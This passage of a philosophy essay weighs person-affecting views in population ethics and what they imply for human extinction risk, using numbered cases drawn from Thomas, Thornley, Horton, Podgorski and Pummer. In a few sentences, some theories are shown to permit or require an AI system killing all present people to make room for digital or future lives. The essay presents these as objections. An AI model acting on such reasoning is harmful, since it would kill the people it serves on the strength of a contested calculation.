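Preferring extinction to the mixed future is much more controversial, and it requires the further belief that good lives can't make up for bad ones. Someone can hold that only actual people have complaints and still reject this belief, as Horton and Podgorski do.

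None of these views ranks extinction above the degraded future when those are the only two options. But harm minimisation does when a third option would have been better for the same people, as in the health service example. So does Roberts's restricted neutrality, on which adding happy people is neutral only if no available outcome would be better for any of them. Thomas's wide, hard view rules out the degraded future when careful development is also possible, even though the two futures would contain different people.

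Thomas's theories concern what we ought to choose, so he would not describe any of these as claims about which outcome is better. He suggests that the value of outcomes may still depend on total welfare. If so, someone could think quiet extinction much worse than the degraded future and still think it permissible. This view of value is harder to combine with the wide, hard verdict on careful development, which would require us to choose the outcome with 120 units of welfare over the one with 8,100.

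The distinction between bad futures and missing ones also affects which risks we should remove. Thomas imagines that the future will probably go very well, but that there is a small chance of extinction and an equally small chance of a drab future, whose people have lives that are on average barely worth living and in some cases bad. We could remove either risk, and doing so would burden present people equally in both cases. On his hard views, we should remove the risk of the drab future, and we may not burden present people to remove the risk of extinction if the only alternative is doing nothing. His soft views, on which good lives can justify a burden on present people, allow us to remove either risk. None of the four theories he constructs requires us to remove the risk of extinction.

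### Good lives as a justification

Harm minimisation rejects the mixed future because it gives no weight to the ninety good lives. Thomas replies with Gert's distinction between reasons that require an act and reasons that merely justify it. If your friend falls ill abroad, her illness may justify giving up a good job to look after her, which would otherwise be foolish, but it doesn't require you to do so. Similarly, the ninety good lives might justify creating a population that includes ten bad ones, although we would do nothing wrong by creating no one. McMahan draws a related distinction between considerations that give us reasons and those that only cancel other reasons.

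Thomas's formulas let good lives offset complaints but not outweigh them. If the complaints against a mixed future total 50 and its good lives total 1,800, the good lives reduce the complaints to zero and the remaining 1,750 has no effect. We may therefore choose either the mixed future or extinction.

This works well if everyone had the same chance of being lucky, because each of the ten people at −5 faced a risk worth taking. It works less well if we know in advance who will suffer. Suppose the ten are conscious AI systems, built to do work that makes them miserable, and the ninety are the people they serve. Their designers could not tell them that they had a fair chance of happiness. But under Thomas's principles it doesn't matter who gets which life, so the good lives of the ninety would still justify the misery of the ten. Anyone who objects needs a complaint that other people's happiness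 can't offset, such as one about exploitation.

Thomas finds it puzzling that good lives could justify creating people who suffer but not a loss to people who already exist. On his wide, soft view, they can justify both. The surplus good lives offset the present generation's loss of 20, so that loss no longer counts against careful development when the alternative is quiet extinction. Careful development still beats the degraded future by 5,980. If all three outcomes are available, we may choose careful development or quiet extinction, but not the degraded future. This seems to me the most reasonable verdict that any of these theories gives, at least for people who accept the procreation asymmetry.

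But suppose no one would otherwise live after the ten present people. The soft view then also permits an AI system to kill them to make way for a hundred happy digital people, because the digital people's welfare of 8,000 more than offsets the 80 that the ten lose. The hard view forbids this. Anyone who adopts the soft view for its verdict on careful development therefore also needs to add a right not to be killed.

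Thomas mentions a less violent example from Roberts. If we can either feed a starving child or create another happy child, we ought to feed the starving one. A soft view might allow us to create the happy child instead. He isn't sure that this counts against soft views, since our reaction may have more to do with our power over a child who is already starving in front of us.

### Complaints that only favour another populated future

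Another way to avoid the argument for extinction is to limit what a complaint can support. If someone has a welfare level of 20 but could have had 30, her complaint is a reason to choose the future in which she has 30. Thornley argues that it is no reason to choose a future in which she never exists, just as the fact that a stranger received £10 instead of £11 is no reason to think they should have received nothing.

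This resolves the health service case. Whether the government builds in the north or the south, people in the other region can complain, but neither complaint favours extinction. It also resolves the twins case and Eve's complaint that she could have had 100.

If complaints counted only when we compared one populated future with another, the hundred people at −5 in the miserable future would have no complaint when the alternative was quiet extinction, and creating them would be permissible. We therefore need a narrower rule, on which a complaint can count in favour of a person's never existing only if that person's life is bad. The ten people in the mixed future keep their complaint under this rule, so the rule must be combined with Gert's distinction or something like it. The rule also doesn't help with the choice between careful development and quiet extinction, since the present people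 exist in both outcomes and can complain about having 10 instead of 12.

Podgorski's theory combines the two ideas. On his account, people have complaints against one option relative to another, and anyone who has a good life under the first option but doesn't exist under the second answers those complaints. One option defeats another if it leaves a smaller total of unanswered complaints. The mixed future and quiet extinction tie because the ninety good lives answer the ten complaints. The two ways of building the health service also tie.

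Podgorski's view runs into difficulties when there are three options. His rule lets us choose any option unless some other option defeats both it and everything it defeats. Thornley tests this rule with a choice between creating Amy at 100, creating Amy at 0 and Bobby at 2, and creating Bobby at 1. It would be outrageous to reduce Amy's life from 100 to 0 so that Bobby could live at 2. But creating both people defeats creating Bobby alone, because Bobby is slightly better off. Creating Amy alone doesn't defeat creating Bobby alone, because the two options have no one in common and both lives are good. Podgorski's rule therefore permits us to reduce Amy's life to 0, just because we could have given Bobby a slightly worse life.

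Horton instead asks which complaints are reasonable. Roughly, a person can reasonably object to what we did only if another option would have been better for her, given a greater total to the people who exist, and not itself been open to a reasonable objection. People in the south can't reasonably object to a health service in the north, because building in the south would have given everyone the same total. The ten people at −5 can't reasonably object to the mixed future, because extinction would have left the later people with less in total.

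But Horton's theory doesn't fully avoid the problem of improvable lives. Thornley supposes that we can create Amy alone with welfare 1, Amy and Bobby both at 49, or Bobby alone at 100. Bobby can reasonably object to having 49, since he could have had 100 and the total would have been greater. So on Horton's view we may not create both at 49, but we may create Amy alone at 1. Horton could reply that we shouldn't settle for 49 each when Bobby could have had 100, but then it is hard to see why we may settle for Amy at 1. In *Improving Lives and Avoiding Harm*, Campbell and Kaczmarek examine the theories of McDermott, Horton, Thomas and Podgorski, and find that each seems to answer the problem of improvable lives adequately but faces other problems just as severe.

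### Preferring extinction without killing anyone

People who accept that extinction would sometimes be preferable can point out that this doesn't entitle anyone to bring it about by force. The procreation asymmetry is about creating people, not killing them. McMahan (2024), in *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?*, counts the asymmetry among the claims about procreation that most secular people in the West accept, and few of them think it supports murder.

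Harm minimisation doesn't by itself secure this distinction. In the mixed future, the ten miserable people suffer 50 units of harm in total. Violent extinction would do 80 units, because each present person would have 4 instead of 12, so the view forbids the killing. But the case for killing gets stronger as the number of later people grows in the same proportions. If there would be a thousand, a hundred would live at −5, for a total of 500 units of harm, and the view would require an AI system to kill everyone alive, even though the other nine hundred would have had good lives.

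Meacham acknowledges that his theory considers only welfare, and that we may also need to account for rights. If people have a right not to be killed, no one may carry out the killing. But the theory would still imply that the present generation should not have children, and a right to have children would only protect those who had them anyway.

A right not to be killed also would not require us to prevent extinction from other causes. Suppose an asteroid is about to kill the ten present people, and a government could divert it at no cost. If the government does nothing, it kills no one, and the ten lose 80 units of welfare between them. If it diverts the asteroid, a thousand later people will be born, and a hundred of them will have slightly bad lives. The present people could demand that the government save them, but harm minimisation implies that it should let the asteroid hit, because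 their complaints total 80 and the later people's total 500.

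## Whether person-affecting views stay consistent when options are added or choices come in sequence

Horton's and Podgorski's theories avoid ranking extinction above a future with some misery, but both give strange verdicts when there are three options. Thornley argues that every person-affecting view, including any that nobody has thought of yet, faces problems of this kind. The argument relies only on the claim that defines these views, that we may create people who would have good lives but don't have to, other things equal. Thornley starts from the choice between creating Amy with welfare 1 and creating Bobby with welfare 100. Narrow views let us create Amy, and Thornley tests them by adding a third option. Wide views don't, so the test for them splits the choice into two steps.

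### A third option for narrow views

In a case called Expanded Non-Identity, we can create Amy, Bobby or both.

| Option | Amy's welfare | Bobby's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Amy alone | 1 | Never exists |
| Bobby alone | Never exists | 100 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |

Suppose a narrow view says that we may still create Amy alone. Creating both people would be better for Amy, would add only a person with a good life, and would leave the two equally well off. The view would therefore let us choose an option that is worse for the only person in it, just to avoid creating someone else who would be glad to be alive. A defender could answer that creating both harms Bobby, who could have had 100. But this is harm only in the technical sense, and Bobby's life at 10 might contain very little suffering. His loss is a reason to create him alone at 100, but not to create Amy alone, because then he would never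 exist.

Suppose instead that we may create both. Doing so reduces Bobby's welfare from 100 to 10, and all we gain is Amy's mediocre life. The result is worse still if Bobby could have had 1,000. Defenders of person-affecting views often accuse utilitarians of being willing to make people worse off to add more people, but here a utilitarian who adds up welfare would refuse, because the total would fall from 100 to 20. A defender might say that we can treat Bobby this way because we didn't have to create him. Thornley replies that it is important not to make a particular person worse off, even if we could have chosen not to create them.

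The remaining possibility is that creating Bobby alone is the only permissible choice. Thornley thinks this is the right verdict, but it is awkward for a narrow view, which permits creating Amy when the only alternative is creating Bobby. Adding the option of creating both makes it wrong to create Amy alone, even though creating both is itself wrong. Thornley compares this to a story in which the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser orders apple pie instead of blueberry, then switches to blueberry when he learns that there is also cherry.

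Defenders can point out that their views already make what we may do depend on what else we could do, as ordinary morality sometimes does. For example, the passer-by who would lose both arms may save just one trapped child only if she can't save both. But she is allowed to save both, whereas Thornley objects that on person-affecting views, an option we must not choose can still rule out another.

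A better reply is that cherry pie has no bearing on the merits of apple pie, whereas the option of creating both does affect Amy. With that option she could have had 10, so creating her at 1 now leaves her worse off than she could have been. Thornley answers that this complaint also backfires, since we would respond to Amy's having too little by not creating her. We can't be switching to Bobby for his sake either, because on a narrow view his interests gave us no duty to create him when there were only two options. If we switch for no one's sake, the view has lost much of what made it person-affecting.

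This still seems the least bad of the three verdicts. It recommends a good choice, and the objection is only to how the permissions change when options are added or removed. Many voting methods have a similar fault, since a candidate who can't win may change who does. People put up with it because other methods have faults too.

Thornley adds that we can adjust the numbers for anyone who finds one of the other verdicts easy to accept. If both would have 20, creating Amy alone at 1 is harder to defend, and if both would have 2, creating both is harder to defend.

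The same problem could arise for a company that builds conscious AI systems. Suppose it can run a hundred systems of an old design at a welfare level of 20, or a hundred of a new design at 80. On a narrow view, it may do either. Then an engineer finds a way for all two hundred to share the computing power, at 25 each. If the company may still run only the old systems, it may leave them at 20 when they could have had 25 and another hundred systems could have had good lives. If it may run all two hundred, it may give each new system 25 instead of 80 to make room for the old ones. If it must run only the new systems, the discovery has made it wrong to run only the old ones, even though using the discovery would also be wrong.

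### Two levers for wide views

On a wide view, we must create Bobby in the original choice, so forbidding the other two options in Expanded Non-Identity changes nothing. Thornley's test for these views uses two levers. If we pull the left lever, we create Amy at 1. If we leave the right lever alone, we create Bobby at 100, and if we pull it, he never exists. In One-Shot Non-Identity, a rope ties the levers together, so we have to pull both or neither. In Two-Shot Non-Identity, there is no rope, and we make an irreversible decision about the left lever before deciding about the right one.

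Thornley derives a contradiction as follows:

1. With the rope, it is wrong to pull both levers, because we would create Amy instead of Bobby. This is what makes the view wide.
2. The rope makes no moral difference, so it is also wrong to pull both levers without it.
3. It isn't wrong to pull the left lever, which gives Amy a good life and leaves us free to create Bobby.
4. So if we have pulled the left lever, it is wrong to pull the right one.
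5. Whether it is wrong to pull the right lever doesn't depend on what we did earlier.
6. So it is wrong to pull the right lever even if we never created Amy. In other words, we must create Bobby whatever we did before.

The conclusion contradicts the claim that we need not create people with good lives. To avoid it, someone who holds a wide view has to reject step 2, 3 or 5.

In an AI version of this case, one generation decides whether to permit an AI policy that would lead to a hundred people living at welfare level 20. A century later, another generation decides whether to found a settlement where a different hundred people would live at level 80. Neither decision makes anyone worse off, and the settlement wouldn't affect the people at 20. If one generation had to choose between the two populations, a wide view would require choosing the one at 80. It is less clear whether the later generation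 must found the settlement if the earlier one has already permitted the policy.

If we apply Thomas's wide formula to one decision at a time, the two generations could end up with the degraded population and no settlement without doing anything wrong. Each decision only adds good lives, which the formula treats as a surplus and ignores. Yet the formula gives a reason of strength 6,000 against choosing the same result in a single decision. Thornley objects to treating the two cases differently, because it makes no difference to Amy or Bobby whether we pull the levers together or one after the other. A government could also get around such a rule by giving the two decisions to separate ministries.

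One reply is that removing the rope not only separates the decisions but also lets us create both people or neither, and these extra options may make it permissible to create Amy alone. But we can still create Bobby alone, and wide views were meant to stop us from choosing a worse-off person over a better-off one. The reply may also undermine the verdict that made wide views attractive, that Clare ought to wait before conceiving. A woman in her position could often have one child now and another later, so her choice may be more like the one without the rope.

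Someone could instead reject step 3 and say that it is wrong to pull the left lever, because we might go on to create only Amy. This is hard to believe if Amy would have 99 and Bobby 100. It would also forbid people to have a child whenever they could later have a happier one, even if they could have both. A milder version makes it wrong to create Amy only if we intend not to create Bobby. Thornley replies that most philosophers doubt that intentions alone can make an act wrong, and that those who disagree have in mind intentions such as malice or selfishness. On a person-affecting view, intending not to create Bobby isn't bad. The milder version also implies that we acted wrongly even if we later changed our minds and created him.

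Defenders could say that we should judge whole plans. Before either decision, "create Amy and then not Bobby" is a bad plan, because we could still create Bobby alone. Once we have created Amy, that option is gone, and we may create Bobby or not. This is a sensible way to think about one person's choices over time, but it suits two generations less well, because they may never have shared a plan. It also doesn't explain why we should have made a better plan, since following one would do nothing for Amy, and on these views we don't owe it to Bobby to create him.

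### Whether a later duty can depend on an earlier decision

The last response is to reject step 5 and say that we must create Bobby if we have already created Amy, but not otherwise. Thornley imagines a friend asking whether to have a child. On this view, the answer would depend on our friend's past as well as on how happy the child would be and how the birth would affect other people. If an earlier child had a worse life than this one would have, our friend would be required to have the new child. If our friend had once decided against having a child who would have been happier, it would be wrong to have this one, however wonderful its life.

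The later generation would be in the same position. It would have to found the settlement at 80 if its predecessors had permitted a population at 20, but not if they had left the land empty. If they had turned down a population at 90, it would be forbidden to found the settlement.

Duties often depend on what someone did earlier. A government that floods a village must rehouse the villagers, and a later government may inherit that duty. But the government owes this duty to the villagers, who will be better off if they are rehoused. The people at 20 gain nothing from the settlement. The later generation could have an ordinary duty to them if they did gain, for instance because the settlers would trade with them or help them escape, but Thornley's case rules this out. Amy already exists, and what happens to Bobby doesn't affect her.

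Hare's and Frick's explanations for wide verdicts therefore don't help here. Frick's selection requirement, for example, applies when we are choosing which of two people to create, but only Bobby is left to create. If we must create him for his own sake, it is hard to see why that duty should depend on Amy. So the later generation's duty can't plausibly depend on the earlier decision unless fulfilling the duty would do something for the people that decision affected, or the two generations had undertaken something together.

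### Verdicts that depend on suffering

Some views are narrow in some cases and wide in others. Pummer (2024), in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, argues that it matters why one life is worse than another. Like Thomas, Pummer uses Gert's distinction between reasons that require an act and reasons that only justify it. Thomas applies it to people's overall welfare, but Pummer applies it to the happiness and suffering within each life. Any suffering in a life is a reason against creating it, even if the life is good overall. Happiness can justify creating a life but never requires us to, and it justifies creating one person instead of another only if this results in more happiness.

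In each of these cases, we can create Amy, Bobby or no one:

| Amy's life | Bobby's life | May we create Amy? |
|---|---|---|
| 60 years of happiness, 6 months of suffering | 60 years of happiness, no suffering | No |
| 40 years of happiness, no suffering | 60 years of happiness, no suffering | Yes |
| 40 years of happiness, 6 months of suffering | 60 years of happiness, 6 months of suffering | No |

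In the top row, Amy's suffering counts against creating her, and she has no extra happiness to justify it. In the middle row, nobody has grounds to object. Many people think it would be wrong to create Amy there too, but Pummer suspects that they aren't imagining a life without any suffering. To imagine one, we have to picture her appearing fully grown on an empty planet, enjoying food and mathematics, and never feeling even slightly bored.

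The bottom row needs a further principle, which Pummer calls silencing. Suppose pressing a button would save Fred from a broken toe and also create someone with sixty years of happiness and six months of suffering. Pummer thinks you must press it, although six months of suffering is worse than a broken toe. The happiness must therefore weaken the reason the suffering gives us against creating that person, and not merely make it permissible to ignore that reason. Bobby's twenty extra years of happiness weaken the reason against creating him in the same way, so the reason against creating Amy is stronger.

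In practice, this makes the view fairly wide. People in a degraded future would almost certainly suffer more than people in a better one, or suffer as much with less happiness to make up for it, so it would usually be wrong to choose that future. Pummer reaches a similar conclusion about climate policy. The exception could matter more for artificial minds, since a company might be able to design conscious systems that never suffer. On this view, it could then create systems at 20 instead of different ones at 80 without doing wrong.

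Pummer's view still runs into problems with Thornley's tests. Suppose nobody in Expanded Non-Identity suffers. Pummer accepts that if we create someone, we have a reason to make that person as happy as we can. So creating Amy alone loses to creating both, and creating both loses to creating Bobby alone. On Pummer's rule, an option is wrong if it loses to any alternative, even one that is itself wrong. Creating Bobby alone is therefore the only permissible option, although we could have created Amy alone if creating both had been impossible. If Amy is worse off because she suffers, the view is wide and the problem arises with the levers instead. When we make the choices one at a time, Amy's happiness can justify creating her and nothing requires us to create Bobby. We may therefore create Amy and not Bobby through two separate choices, although we may not do so in a single choice.

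Pummer also discusses a case that Parfit put to the philosopher Larry Temkin in the 1980s. We can create Amy at welfare level 100 and Bobby at 50, Bobby at 100 and Carley at 50, or Carley at 100 and Amy at 50. Whatever we do, someone has 50 who could have had 100, so on a person-affecting view every option is worse than another. We might permit whichever option is worse by the smallest margin, or hold that the happiness in each option justifies choosing it. Pummer leaves open which of these or similar responses to adopt.

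### People who divide

In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley argues separately against the claim that these views have better implications than their rivals. Utilitarians who add up expected welfare may have to create happy people instead of helping people who already exist, or make huge sacrifices for a tiny chance of a large future population. Person-affecting views seem to avoid these implications by giving less weight to extra people, who exist only if we make a particular choice. Thornley asks who counts as extra if a person divides.

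Suppose surgeons can split Anna's brain and put each half into a copy of her body. The two resulting people, Lefty and Righty, would each have her memories and character. Without the operation, Anna's lifetime welfare is 80. With it, her welfare before the split is 70, and then Lefty and Righty have 100 each.

If both are extra people, hard views forbid the operation and soft views allow us to refuse it. But the operation seems good for Anna. If only the left half of her brain survived, we would say that she lived on as Lefty and did very well. As Parfit asked, "How could a double success be a failure?" A view that lets us refuse her the operation seems to give her interests too little weight. We can't say that only Lefty or only Righty is extra, because there is no relevant difference between them.

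We might count Lefty and Righty, the two people Anna splits into, at half weight each, perhaps because it is indeterminate which one is extra. Thornley tests this with an operation that gives Anna 10 before the split and Lefty and Righty 60 each afterwards. At half weight, that comes to 70, less than the 80 Anna would have without the operation. A second operation would give Anna 10, Lefty 90 and Righty 10. This seems better for Anna than no operation, since she would have 100 if Righty never existed, and Righty's existence shouldn't make her worse off. But the first operation is better than the second, because 60 each is more equal than 90 and 10 and gives more in total. So the first operation must also be better for Anna than no operation, and counting at half weight gives the wrong answer.

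If neither is extra, both count in full, and the familiar problems return. It could be right to divide everyone with a wonderful life into a great many people whose lives are barely worth living. If people reproduced by dividing, the eight billion now alive might have to give up nearly everything good in their lives for a small chance of 100 quadrillion good lives later. On these figures, a chance of about 1 in 12 million would be enough. (Thornley's own figure, 8 in 10 million, is ten times too high.)

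A defender can say that these sacrifices are less troubling because they benefit the people who make them. For the sacrifice with a tiny chance of success, Thornley admits to having "run out of arguments" and doesn't think this makes much difference. Many people will think it does, since we are usually freer to gamble with our own prospects than with someone else's. Thornley's argument is stronger when dividing one person competes with relieving another's suffering, because the person left to suffer gets nothing in return. If people could copy their minds, a government might have to decide whether to pay for a rich man's thousandth copy or for a poor woman's medicine.

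### How much follows for extinction risk

Thornley concludes that individuals and governments should do more to reduce the risk of human extinction this century. If every person-affecting view is false, some other kind of view must be true, and many of the others imply that happy future generations give us a reason to prevent extinction, and a strong one if there could be very many of them.

Each step is reasonable, but there is a large gap between the first and the last. Thornley's argument is about cases in which nothing else is at stake. Even if we had a duty to create Bobby when doing so required no sacrifice, the duty might disappear as soon as it required one. In another case, which Thornley credits to a referee, everyone alive will have a wonderful life, but there will be no later generations unless one person puts up with the slight pain of scratching a finger. Hard views forbid the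 scratch, and soft views permit leaving the finger alone. Both verdicts are hard to accept, but we can reject them without thinking that people must make much larger sacrifices so that later generations exist.

In the five-outcome example, careful development is better than quiet extinction if later people's welfare has more than 1/400 of the usual weight. Justifying efforts to reduce extinction risk in practice may require a much higher weight. Thornley compares giving $4,500 to a malaria charity, which would save a child who lives another 70 years, with giving it to a charity that works to prevent nuclear war. If the second gift raised humanity's chance of surviving the century by 1 in 10 quadrillion, and survival would lead to 100 quadrillion good lives, the gift would add ten lives on average, or 700 years. It would do more good than the first gift only if years in those lives have more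 than a tenth of the weight of the child's, and if it makes sense to multiply such a tiny chance by such a large number. Thornley says that rejecting person-affecting views doesn't by itself commit us to giving to the nuclear charity.

Some of the alternatives wouldn't support the conclusion either. On one kind of view, adding a life makes things better only if that life is much better than one barely worth living. Someone who holds such a view might not mind losing a future in which lives fall short of that.

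Thornley shows that each person-affecting view has an implication that is hard to believe. This is a weaker objection than inconsistency because, as Thornley acknowledges, other theories have such implications too. Part of the difficulty comes from Parfit's Mere Addition Paradox, another series of plausible steps that leads to the Repugnant Conclusion. Stewart finds that the paradox remains even if we ask only which options we may choose, without ranking outcomes, as long as the order in which we consider the options doesn't affect what we choose.

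Anyone who thinks all the theories have serious problems will probably divide their confidence among them. One way to act on this is to multiply the strength of each theory's verdict by the chance that the theory is true. Careful development is better than quiet extinction by 7,980 on the total view and worse by 20 on a hard view, so this method favors careful development if we give the total view more than a 1 in 400 chance of being true. But the method assumes that the two theories measure strength on the same scale, and it lets the theory with the largest numbers determine almost every choice. Someone who rejected the total view as too demanding would then face nearly the same demands again.

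People who hold a person-affecting view can still agree that governments should do more to reduce the risk. Thornley notes that the interests of people alive today give us some reason to reduce it, and that a government may be doing too little even for them. Pummer denies that the happiness of possible people puts us under any moral pressure to avoid extinction, but accepts that other considerations do. They would disagree about how much to spend once people alive today were safe, and about a quiet extinction that everyone had chosen.
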